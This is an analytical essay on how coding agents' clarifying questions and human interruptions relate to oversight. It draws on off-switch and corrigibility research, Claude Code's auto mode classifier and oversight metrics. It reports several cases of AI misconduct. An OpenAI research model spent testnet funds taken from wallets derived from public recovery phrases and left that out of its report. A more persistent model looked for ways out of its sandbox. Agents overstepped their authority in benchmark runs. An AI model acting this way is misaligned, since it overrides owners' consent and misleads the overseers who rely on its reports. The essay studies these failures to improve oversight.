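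The method guarantees that the actions the robot keeps will include the right one in at least 90% of new tasks, on average. If the person always picks the right action when asked and the robot carries it out properly, the robot will succeed at least 90% of the time. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the whole sequence.

This works even if the model's scores are inaccurate, but the new tasks must come from the same mix as the practice tasks, and the right action must be among the options. Ren and colleagues included a "none of these" option for cases where the model's list was incomplete.

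The guarantee limits failures but not needless questions. A model with useless scores could meet it by asking almost every time, so researchers still need to measure precision. The guarantee also holds only on average. If three quarters of a robot's tasks were routine, it could reach 90% by succeeding on all of those and on just 60% of the difficult ones.

These conditions are harder to meet for a coding agent. It rarely chooses from a short list of options, its users give it new kinds of work as it improves, and a new model can make the old practice scores irrelevant. The method also doesn't account for L unless someone builds it in. A team could set a stricter threshold for changes to a live database than for changes to a draft page, but it would need separate practice tasks for each.

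### What needless questions cost

Better recall usually comes with more needless questions, so a team must decide how many to accept. The results for CONTRA and ClarifyGPT show how that number depends on L. We again assume that a question takes 3 minutes, that a model guesses wrong on half of the gaps it doesn't ask about, and that a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes.

For every 100 needed questions, switching GPT-5.5 from an ordinary prompt to CONTRA adds about 48 questions, 22 of which are needed. The extra questions take 144 minutes to answer and save about 330 minutes of rework, so the switch is worthwhile. Switching GPT-5-mini to ClarifyGPT adds about 206 questions, 23 of which are needed. These take 618 minutes to answer and save about 345 minutes of rework, so the developer would be better off without them. If a wrong guess led to 120 minutes of rework, the same questions would save about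 1,380 minutes, and switching to ClarifyGPT would be worthwhile too.

An agent can spare the user some questions by looking for the answers itself. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v2 got file locations from the user on 31% of issues and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 9%, although the models could have found them in the code. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the project first and then asked about the behavior the user wanted, which only the user could tell them.

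Asking several questions in one message also helps. Li and colleagues observed that GPT5-Coder tended to do this, while Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about one detail, wait for the answer and then ask about another. The developer might answer the same number of questions either way, but she has to return to the task more often with Qwen2.5-Coder.

The calculation above assumes that every question takes 3 minutes and every answer is equally good, which is unlikely after 200 questions. Some developers in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied had told their agents to stop asking for confirmation. Others might answer less carefully as questions accumulate, as seems to have happened with permission prompts in Anthropic's planted-command test.

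If the developer's answer prevents a wrong guess only half the time, asking is worthwhile only when half of p × L exceeds c. With L at 30 minutes and c at 3, the break-even chance of a wrong guess rises from 10% to 20%. An agent that asks many needless questions can make its useful ones less valuable, because the developer may be clicking the first option without reading it by the time the agent asks about the login page.

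## Whether asking questions shows deference to human control

Deference means leaving a decision to a person, and an agent can ask many questions without doing that. Under the cost rule for asking, an agent that is sure of the answer never has to ask, so it could follow the rule perfectly and still make decisions that belong to someone else.

### Facts, preferences and authority

In the shop example, the agent might ask the developer any of these:

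- "What do you see when you open the page on your phone?"
- "Should the page include cancelled orders?"
- "Without a login, anyone with an order number could see a customer's address. Do you want to allow that?"

The agent asks the developer about the phone to learn a fact, and it would have no reason to ask if it could open the page on a phone itself. The question about cancelled orders concerns her preferences. It shows some deference, because the agent treats her wishes as settling the matter, but the agent no longer has that reason to ask once it can predict her answer. The question about the login concerns authority, because exposing customers' addresses is her decision even if the agent correctly predicts that she will say yes.

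*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) distinguishes technical permission, where the system won't block an action, from delegation, where someone has assigned the agent the work. An engineer may have the access to restart another team's service, but she oversteps if she does so without being asked. Access controls enforce technical permission, while delegation depends mostly on review and convention. A log showing that the system allowed every action therefore doesn't show that anyone delegated the work.

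A user's answer about a detail doesn't authorize the agent to act either. In an example from Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an employee asks a company assistant for access to a dashboard. If two dashboards match, the assistant asks which one she means. Her answer doesn't settle whether the assistant may give her access to it.

It is often unclear from a question's wording why an agent asked it. An agent that asks "Shall I delete the old table?" may be unsure what the developer wants, or it may recognize that the decision is hers. The two could be told apart only if the agent already knew her answer, because an agent that recognized her authority would still ask. Among the reasons Anthropic found for Claude Code's stops, only the requests for approval, about 11%, look much like questions about authority, and some of those may come from ordinary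 doubt.

An agent may also stop because it can't find a way to continue. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models returned to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they ran, but a more persistent model often looked for ways out. Interpreting the earlier stops as respect for the sandbox would have led to a wrong prediction about the later model.

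### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly how good the action would be for her.

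Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once yields an average of:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting yields:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by deferring, even though it thought the action was probably good. It gains only because the human's choice depends on the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting could never beat the better of its other two options.

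Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one is worth −10, and not acting is worth 0. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting yields 9.8 on average and deferring yields 9.9. If asking the human a question lowered the payoff by even 0.2, the robot would do better to act without asking.

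People also make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability q, she stops some good actions and allows some bad ones, and deferring in the first example yields:

0.6 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.4 × q × 10 = 6 − 10q

This beats acting at once only while q is below 0.4. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives:

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Gain from deferring | Deferring pays if the human errs less than |
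|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% of the time |

In every row, the human has to be wrong less often than the robot would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

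These calculations assume that the human is equally likely to err in either direction, but this may not be true of people who supervise coding agents. In Anthropic's planted-command test, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the human in the first example refused bad actions at that rate and allowed every good one, deferring would yield 6 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 10, or about 2.5. That is still better than acting at once, but most of the gain of 4 is lost.

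A designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because the robot would then be of little use. The model also covers just one decision, in which the human's choice is the only new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source of information might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

In this game, deference depends on uncertainty about preferences and on the human's competence. A later model, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), likewise finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Neither model gives the human a right to decide that still holds when the robot is sure. The game explains well why an agent might ask about cancelled orders, but under it an agent that is confident about the login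 has no reason to ask.

### Whether a better-informed agent should defer less

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that it can be good for a robot to become less obedient over time. In the paper's setup, a human gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot infers her preferences from these orders. Because her orders sometimes don't serve her preferences, a robot with an accurate model of those preferences can do better for her than one that always obeys. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

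"Should Robots be Obedient?" gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when she thinks it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Similarly, a coding agent that has worked with the same developer for months may have learned that she always leaves out cancelled orders, and it would be tiresome if it kept asking whether to include them.

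The argument depends on the robot having the right model of what the human cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models were missing some of the features that mattered to the human. These robots obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse for her than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features as well erred towards obedience, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose a coding agent's model of the developer covers speed and convenience but not her customers' privacy. It could learn her preferences for years without becoming uncertain about the login.

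Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a feature is missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, and the designer checks how often the robot's own estimate, based on a single order, would have led it to the same action. If the model is adequate, the two should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

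*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) extends the worry about wrong models with an example in which there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error in the agent's reward function, the formula it uses to score outcomes. There is also a 50% chance that the human's preferences make this error disastrous. In the 5% of cases where both are true, the agent ignores an order to shut down and she loses 50. That loss averages 2.5 per game, which is more than the most she can gain, 2. The agent's uncertainty about her preferences doesn't help, because the faulty agent would choose the same path whichever preferences it thought she had.

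If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to shut down on command, the human can achieve an average of +0.9. This protection fails if the agent can avoid the situations where the command works. Carey argues that an off switch should depend on something small that engineers can check, such as a single verified module, rather than on the agent having a correct model of human values. The Escape key in Claude Code comes fairly close to this design.

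*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on one objective for everything. It proves that an agent that maximizes a single reward can't meet all five of a standard set of conditions for corrigibility (being open to correction and shutdown) across a class of environments with a shutdown action and a way to tamper with the reward. The proof is about idealized agents, and a language model may not strictly maximize a single reward. The result still makes it risky to assume that an agent trained to ask when it is unsure will also accept correction when it is sure.

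### Who chooses the questions

Anthropic calls agent-initiated stops "an important kind of oversight in deployed systems" and says that training models to recognize and act on their own uncertainty is an important safety property. A good reason to agree is that an agent reads far more of the project during a session than its user does, so it may be the only one able to notice, for example, that the project has two databases.

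If questions are a kind of oversight, the agent chooses which of its decisions a person oversees. Suppose an agent makes 20 important decisions in a week, and the developer would have decided six of them differently. The agent is unsure about four of the six and asks. It is sure about the other two and goes ahead. The log shows four good questions, four answers and an agent that followed every answer, but the agent never asked her about the two decisions it got wrong. She most needed some other check on those two, because the agent's confidence was misplaced.

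The agent usually also chooses which options to offer. If it asks whether customers should open the page from an email or the shop's menu, the developer may never consider whether customers should log in. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that stopping to ask is, in a sense, a form of agency.

Users seem to have more trouble with agents that fail to ask than with agents that ask too much. Among the user reports classified in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 4.2% involved an agent that took a consequential step without asking permission, and 1.2% involved one that asked unnecessarily. Users may be more likely to report a deleted file than a tedious question, which could explain part of the gap.

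Some writers would therefore not leave the agent to decide whether to ask. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) argues that the surrounding system should require fresh authorization when an agent's workaround materially changes the task. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes a similar point about who sets an agent's limits: at run time, the agent "operates within the policy; it does not author it."

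Anthropic would presumably reply that it never proposed to rely on questions alone. It describes a model's ability to recognize its own uncertainty as a complement to permission systems and human oversight. Fixed rules also have gaps, since nobody is likely to write one for choosing between two databases that would both work. When a rule does trigger a permission prompt, the person may approve it without reading it.

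Permission rules add more to an agent's own questions when the two miss different decisions. Suppose that, of the decisions that need a person, the agent misses 40% and the rules miss 50%. If the misses are unrelated, only 20% get past both. If the rules miss everything the agent misses, 40% still get through, and the rules have added nothing. A rule that requires approval for any change to who can see customer data is valuable because it applies even when the agent is sure.

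The reply is a convincing defence of training agents to ask questions, but it doesn't justify treating a high question rate as a sign that people are in control, because the rate covers only the decisions the agent chose to ask about.

### An agent that spent someone else's funds

On June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was working on a cryptocurrency trading prototype. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the model had to deploy programs on Sepolia, a test network whose currency has no monetary value. It needed some of this currency to pay the fees, but it couldn't get any from the services that give it away.

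The model wrote a script that derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, the lists of words that unlock a wallet. The script produced 362 addresses, and one account held enough funds. The model considered whether spending them was ethical, reasoned that they were effectively abandoned and worthless, and spent them. Its final report left out where the money came from, and OpenAI didn't discover the incident until September 25.

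The model may well have been right that it did no serious harm, but its error was to treat this as permission. OpenAI recognized in its report on the incident, which Tom's Guide quotes, that a model can decide an action is probably harmless and go ahead without the owner's consent. By the reasoning of the off-switch game, the choice would not have been a mistake, because an agent gains very little from deferring when it is confident that an action is harmless.

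Clarification requests about the work would not have revealed any of this. The model could sensibly have asked which program to deploy first and which version of the prototype to use. The log would then have recorded two consultations with the user, but the user would not have learned from either question whose money the model was about to spend. The model did raise a question about authority, but only in its own reasoning, where it also answered it.

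One incident can't show how common this is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it more systematically in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, using 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. In each task, the agent could do the job within its authority but could also overstep. A simulated user replied only when the agent contacted it. The simulated user refused any unauthorized action the agent proposed, and it answered questions about details without volunteering the limits of the agent's authority.

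Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when they had consulted the simulated user before completing the task and 21.6% otherwise. If these two groups include every run, agents consulted the user in about a third of runs, and those runs contained nearly a quarter of the oversteps. Asking may reduce overstepping, but agents may also ask more in tasks where the limits are easier to see. Asking did not always prevent overstepping. An agent that asked the simulated user only about details would have received helpful answers but learned nothing about its limits.

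The tasks recreate situations in which agents have overstepped before, so 19.2% is not an estimate of how often they overstep in everyday use. The comparisons within the test are more informative. Overall, agents overstepped about as often with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that there was also no correlation between how often a combination of model and software completed its tasks and how often it overstepped. A more capable agent may ask better questions about the work but be no more likely to respect the limits of its authority.

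To test for deference, a team needs tasks in which the agent knows what to do and is able to do it, but the decision belongs to someone else. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns against writing the limits into the prompt, because the agent then only has to match its actions to the text, and real users rarely list what is off-limits. In the shop example, the team could ask for an order page that customers can open straight from an email, and see whether the agent checks with anyone before removing the login.

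## Why the two rates shift as agents and products change

Suppose a company reviews its developers' coding sessions in January and again in July. In January, 100 of every 1,000 turns need human input. The agent asks for it in 30 of them, people interrupt in another 30, and the work continues without it in the other 40. In July, the agent still asks in 30 turns, but people interrupt in only 12.

The log would show that the question rate stayed at 3% and the interruption rate fell from 3% to 1.2%. It would not show how many turns needed input in July. The table gives two possibilities, assuming for simplicity that every question and interruption was needed:

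| Per 1,000 turns | January | July, if the agent improved | July, if people watch less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns needing human input | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Agent asks | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| People interrupt | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Missed stops | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 70% | 42% |

In January, people caught 30 of the 70 problems that the agent didn't ask about (43%). In July, they caught 12. If the agent had improved by then, that was 12 of 30 (40%), so people are about as alert as before. If it hadn't, they caught only 12 of 70 (17%).

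The answer may also lie in between. If 76 turns needed input in July, people and the agent together would have missed 34, fewer than January's 40, because the agent caused fewer problems. But the catch rate would still have fallen from 60% to 55%, meaning the checks on the agent became slightly weaker.

The same question remains open for the fall in interventions that Anthropic reported among its own staff, because nobody can calculate the catch rate without a count of the turns that needed a person.

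### Four ways the rates can move

Both rates usually change at the same time. Each combination of rises and falls has a harmless explanation and a worrying one, and other evidence in the log can make one of them more likely.

#### More questions, fewer interruptions

The agent may have started asking about things people used to correct. Its questions would then cover the same subjects as the old interruptions, such as which file to edit, and people would also push back less.

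But people may have relaxed because an agent that asks often seems likely to raise anything important. In that case, many of its questions would be about details. Complaints after the turn would continue or grow, and they would be about decisions the agent never mentioned.

#### Fewer questions, more interruptions

People who write fuller instructions leave the agent less to ask about. If they also switch from approving each action to watching the agent work, they will interrupt more. Both changes would be visible in the log, as longer opening messages and fewer permission prompts.

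The worrying explanation is that the agent now guesses where it used to ask. People then have to interrupt it to give instructions it could have asked for, such as "use the copy, not the live database." An increase in these corrections is a bad sign even if people catch every wrong guess, because they can no longer safely leave the agent unwatched.

#### More of both

Harder tasks raise both rates, as Anthropic found when it sorted sessions by complexity. If harder tasks are the only reason the rates change, the rates should stay steady among tasks of similar difficulty. This is only partly reassuring, because harder work also contains more faults that people can miss.

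If both rates rise on the same kind of task, the agent may have become worse at working out what people want. It would ask needless questions and still go in the wrong direction, so pushback would probably rise as well.

#### Fewer of both

Both rates may fall because a better agent can find answers in the code and give people less to correct. In that case, pushback and later repairs would also fall, and the change would probably start when a new model arrived.

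Both rates would also fall if the agent's maker discouraged it from asking questions and users let it run unwatched. The drop would then follow a new setting or habit, and people would find problems later, in code review or after release.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. The company suggests that heavy users were also gaining trust in the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks.

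Other evidence can be as ambiguous as the rates. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65.0% of the lines their agent produced when it wrote almost all the saved code, and 55.9% when they shared the writing with it. The higher figure may mean that the agent's code suited them better or that they checked it less. An automated security scan gives some support to the second explanation, since it found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent wrote almost everything and 0.15 where developers shared the work. But the two groups may have been building different kinds of software.

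### When the users change

An overall rate can rise while every group of users interrupts less. In this example, the starting rates are the ones Anthropic reported for new and experienced users, and the other numbers are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption rate, new users | 5% | 4% |
| Interruption rate, experienced users | 9% | 8% |
| Experienced users' share of turns | 30% | 80% |
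| Overall interruption rate | 6.2% | 7.2% |

The overall rate is an average weighted by each group's share of turns:

Before: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 9% = 6.2%

After: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 8% = 7.2%

The overall interruption rate rose to 7.2% even though the rate fell among both new and experienced users, an example of Simpson's paradox. Experienced users accounted for a growing share of turns, and at the end of the period they interrupted twice as often as new users. If their share had stayed at 30%, the overall rate would have fallen to 5.2%. The overall rise could be misread as a sign that people had started to supervise their agents more closely.

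An influx of new users has the opposite effect. If experienced users' share of turns fell from 60% to 30% and neither group changed its habits, the overall rate would drop from 7.4% to 6.2%. Claude Code's user base grew so quickly in early 2026 that shifts of this size are plausible. Anthropic suggests that this growth may help explain why the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Another possible reason is that people came back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

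The mix of agents and tasks can shift too. Claude Code's share of SWE-chat sessions fell from 85% in the April release to 69% in September, but this didn't distort the question and interruption rates, which cover only Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues found that pushback varied widely by topic, reaching 74% for user interface work. If developers did more of that work, pushback would rise even with the same agent and people.

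### When one stop replaces another

The two rates also affect each other, because a good early question removes the reason for a later interruption. Suppose an agent picks the wrong database in 20 of every 1,000 turns, and its user notices and interrupts in 10 of them. A new version asks which database to use in all 20. Questions rise by 20 and interruptions fall by 10, so total stops rise by 10. The user now decides all 20 cases instead of 10, although the agent may look more demanding. In practice, the new version would also ask in some turns where the agent would have guessed correctly, which would add more questions.

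One question from an agent usually prevents at most one interruption, unless the user would have had to repeat a correction. If interruptions fall by 50 and questions rise by 10, the extra questions can explain only about 10 of the lost interruptions. The rest of the drop must come from better-chosen questions, fewer agent mistakes or users watching less.

An interruption can also make a question from the agent unnecessary. If the developer types "use the copy" while the agent is still reading the project, the agent no longer needs to ask which database she wants.

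A product can let an agent announce a decision instead of asking about it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to one of its 2026 models, suggests giving long-running agents a tool that displays a message to the user without ending the turn. An agent could use it to report "I'm using the copy of the orders database" and carry on. The developer could still object, but she would have to see the message in time and interrupt. The decision would no longer count as a question, and if she agreed or missed the message, it would not count as an interruption either.

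A classifier can lower both rates by blocking actions that might otherwise have led the agent to ask or the user to interrupt. In one incident Anthropic recorded, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. Claude issued a command to delete the branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A more cautious agent would have asked first, and an attentive user might have pressed Escape. In auto mode, the classifier should block the command and tell Claude to find a safer way. If Claude finds one, the log contains neither a question nor an interruption.

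A classifier's block can also lead to a question for the user. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next. Without the classifier, the session might not have paused at that point.

The classifier isn't always a good replacement for a person. Before it allows an action, it has to judge whether the user authorized it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. If the classifier allows the overwrite, an action that needed a person's approval runs without it, and both rates stay low.

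### Plan Mode and auto mode

With Plan Mode, developers raise many of their objections before Claude Code changes anything. Suppose they begin using it in 50 of every 1,000 turns and reject 39% of the plans, the share Anthropic reported for its users. That makes about 20 rejections. If the log records them as interruptions, the interruption rate rises by about 2 percentage points. If the log records them separately, the rate may fall, because developers have already corrected mistakes they would otherwise have interrupted Claude Code to fix.

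Auto mode has probably affected more sessions. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview on its Team plan. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, explains that frequent approval requests had made it impossible to start a large task and walk away. Letting people walk away should reduce interruptions even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before, because people who have left can't interrupt.

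Anthropic designed Claude Code to turn to the user only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running without an interface for asking the user, the software ends the run instead.

On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers, and developers using Claude through the API or a cloud provider, still had to turn auto mode on. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

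The new default could raise or lower the interruption rate, depending on how people worked before. People who used to approve each action no longer get a prompt for most of them, so they may interrupt some actions they would have refused. People who used to let every action run may interrupt less, because a classifier now blocks some of the commands they might have stopped.

Many people were already close to the second case. Figures Anthropic published that August show that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About 48% of active command-line users had written rules that in practice let Claude run almost any code without a permission prompt. Treating the change of default as a switch from human review to a classifier therefore overstates how much human review there was before.

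The classifier also can't explain every drop in interruptions. In Anthropic's first description of auto mode, edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because developers can review and undo them. In the shop example, this would apply to both the edit to the wrong file and the order page without a login. Wu and colleagues found in their survey that developers step in more often because the agent is doing the wrong work than because it is about to run a risky command. Since the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project, if developers interrupt less over wrong files after switching to auto mode, the agent may be making fewer such mistakes or developers may be watching less.

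The classifier changes over time. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then gave it more information about the environment it was protecting. The share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. An update like this can change how often the classifier blocks an agent, and therefore how often the agent turns to the user, even if the model and the users stay the same.

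There is little public evidence of auto mode's overall effect on the two rates. All the rates in Anthropic's February study predate auto mode. SWE-chat covers its launch and first weeks as a default, and Baumann and colleagues found stable rates, which makes a large effect in one direction unlikely. But opposite effects could have cancelled out, and developers who install an extra logging tool may be more likely to choose their own permission settings rather than keep the default.

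A fall in human interruptions is easier to accept if the classifier does better than the people it replaces, as it did in Anthropic's planted-command test. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Someone who stops watching because a classifier is running won't catch those commands either.

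### Instructions not to ask

A product can lower the question rate without changing the model or its permissions. Before the user types anything, the product gives the model instructions, called a system prompt, which can specify when to ask questions.

Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, reports that Claude Code gave its agent such an instruction while he was watching the session with manual approval turned on. According to the instruction, the user "is not watching in real time" and couldn't answer questions mid-task. The agent was to go ahead with reversible actions that followed from the original request, and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope.

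Anthropic almost certainly wrote this text, since its guide to Claude Fable 5 recommends nearly the same wording for automated pipelines. In a pipeline, the statement that nobody is watching would usually be true. The guide doesn't say that Claude Code adds the text when a person is present, so that claim depends on Milco's account.

Milco found the passage in two places in the program's file and concluded that Claude Code adds it only under certain conditions, which he couldn't identify. When he asked Claude about the instruction on his work account, the reply was that it had no such instruction. He suggests that Anthropic may have withheld it from business accounts or been testing it on some users. If he is right about the testing, two people with the same version of Claude Code could have had different question rates for a reason that neither could see.

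According to Anthropic, late in a long session Claude Fable 5 sometimes announces its next step without taking it, or asks for permission when it already has what it needs. The user only has to reply "continue." An instruction that prevents these stops lowers the question rate without taking any real decision away from the user.

The instruction could also stop the agent from asking useful questions. In the shop example, the agent could decide that the choice of database was reversible and make it without asking. It might also treat the order page as reversible because the developer can delete the code, even though she can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has read it.

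If an agent guessed where it might otherwise have asked, it would ask fewer questions, but the effect on interruptions would depend on whether the user was there. Someone in Milco's position would have to interrupt when the agent guessed wrong, so interruptions would rise. If she had left the room, they would stay at zero.

Neither Milco nor Anthropic reports question rates with and without the text, so the size of the effect is unknown. It could be substantial, since rewording the prompt clearly changed how often Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions in the Ambig-SWE test.

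Subtler instructions could also matter. For tasks where Claude Fable 5 plans too much, Anthropic advises telling it to recommend one option instead of surveying them all. In the February study, Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches, so following this advice could noticeably reduce questions.

Companies that build their own agents can push the rate in either direction. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers two opposite sample instructions for requests whose purpose is unclear. One is to infer the most useful action and proceed, and the other is to do research and make recommendations until the user explicitly asks for changes. Users can do the same with standing instructions. Milco added one telling Claude that he was watching and that it should pause whenever his intention was ambiguous.

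### Parallel agents and unattended runs

A person who runs several agents at once has less attention for each. Suppose a developer watches one agent for 100 turns, 10 of which contain a fault, and interrupts at five of the faults. She then runs five agents at once for 100 turns each, with the same fault rate, and divides the same total attention equally among them. If she now catches 10% of the faults instead of 50%, she still interrupts five times, but the interruption rate drops from 5% to 1% of turns, and she misses 45 faults instead of five.

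Newer models make it more common for one agent to supervise others. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 starts parallel subagents more readily than earlier models, and suggests instructing the main agent to intervene when a subagent goes off track. These interventions may look like human interruptions in a log, even though the main agent made them.

When an agent runs overnight, there may be nobody to interrupt it. Anthropic describes one customer, Nuro, whose research agents work through the night and deliver finished code for review by morning. Nuro's engineers can still exercise control by accepting or rejecting the result.

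Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about the Japanese company Rakuten, describes how, before Claude Fable 5, one wrong assumption at the start could waste a run of five hours or a full day, and only a person checking on the agent could catch it. An early question might have prevented the waste, but if nobody was there to answer, the agent could have sat idle until morning.

Unattended runs also distort the overall interruption rate. Suppose a team has 1,000 turns a week in which someone is present, and people interrupt 60 of them, a rate of 6%. If the team adds 1,000 unattended overnight turns a week, the combined rate falls to 3%, even though people interrupt as often as before when they are present.

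## Checking whether human control has declined

A company whose interruption rate has fallen can run five checks on whether its developers still catch the problems that need their intervention. The simplest checks use existing logs, and each rules out one explanation for the fall. The most demanding take staff time and estimate what developers miss.

### Follow the same people

The easiest check controls for changes in who uses the agent and what they use it for. An analyst picks the developers who were active in both periods and groups their turns by task type and length. She then compares each developer's interruption rate in a group, such as bug fixes of five to ten minutes, with that developer's earlier rate in the same group.

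If the average interruption rate among 60 developers fell from 6% to 3%, an analyst should check how many of them changed. If 50 now interrupt less, the cause is probably something that affected nearly everyone, such as a new model or setting. If the drop comes from four heavy users who began running agents overnight, the other 56 may be supervising as closely as before. Giving each developer equal weight keeps those four from dominating the average.

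This method leaves out people who gave up on the agent. They may have interrupted it most, so the analyst should report their early interruption rates separately. The method also can't hold the agent constant, because everyone usually gets the new model, so it can show that the same people interrupt less on the same kind of work, but not whether the agent gave them less reason to.

### Compare groups during a staged change

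When a product changes for only some of its users, the others give an idea of what would have happened without the change. Anthropic created such an opportunity on August 14, 2026, when auto mode became the default on some Claude Code plans but not for Enterprise customers. With invented interruption rates, the comparison would look like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team plan, new default | 6.0% | 4.0% | −2.0 points |
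| Enterprise plan, old default | 5.0% | 4.5% | −0.5 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −1.5 points |

Interruptions fell by half a point even where the default stayed the same, so the new default explains at most the other 1.5 points of the Team plan's drop. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more believable if their rates moved together in the months before August.

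Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier on the affected plans on August 7, so some people may have turned auto mode on a week before it became the default. The "before" period should therefore end by August 6. Enterprise administrators could also make auto mode the default for their own organizations, which would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

The analyst should compare everyone on one plan with everyone on the other, including Team users who kept manual approval. Comparing people who chose auto mode with people who didn't would mix the effect of auto mode with differences between the two groups. Anthropic's claim that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more pull requests may have this problem, since the most productive developers may be the first to try a new mode.

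A drop caused by the new default could still be harmless, because the classifier may be blocking actions that people used to stop. The analyst should therefore make the same comparison for repairs, such as changes that developers reverse within a week. If repairs rise on the Team plan but not on the Enterprise plan, more mistakes are probably going uncaught. A company changing its own internal tools could get clearer evidence by switching a random half of its teams to the new default first.

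### Look at how people answer questions

An agent can ask in 3% of turns all year while the answers become less and less careful. The log usually shows how long people took to answer, how often they accepted the agent's suggestion and how often they never answered:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to answer | 25 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Answers that accept the suggested option | 70% | 93% |
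| Questions left unanswered | 4% | 15% |

These invented figures would be worrying. If a typical question is 60 words long, most people need about 15 seconds to read it, so at least half of the July answers probably came from people who hadn't read the whole question. Long delays are harder to interpret, because the person may have been thinking or away from the computer.

People may be accepting more suggestions because the agent now makes better ones. The company can test this by listing the suggested option second, without a "recommended" label, in a random half of the questions. If people choose the copy of the orders database 90% of the time when it comes first and 85% when it comes second, they are mostly choosing it on its merits. If the figures are 90% and 30%, many are clicking whichever option is on top.

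When a question goes unanswered, the analyst needs to check what the agent did next. If it waited, the human kept control of the decision. If the product let it continue after a few minutes, the agent made the decision itself, and the turn looks like a successful clarification request even though the agent failed to wait for an answer.

Answers late in a session deserve a separate look, because the testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated.

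### Review the turns that nobody stopped

Reviewers can find problems that neither the person nor the agent noticed only by reading turns in which the work ran to the end. Suppose a log has 1,000 turns, and the person or the agent stopped the work in 80 of them. Reviewers judge that 50 of those stops had a good reason and the rest did not, for example because the agent asked a needless question or the person was impatient. They then read a random 200 of the other 920 turns and find 6 in which the work should have stopped for human input.

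Missed stops: 6 ÷ 200 × 920 ≈ 28

Catch rate: 50 ÷ (50 + 28) ≈ 64%

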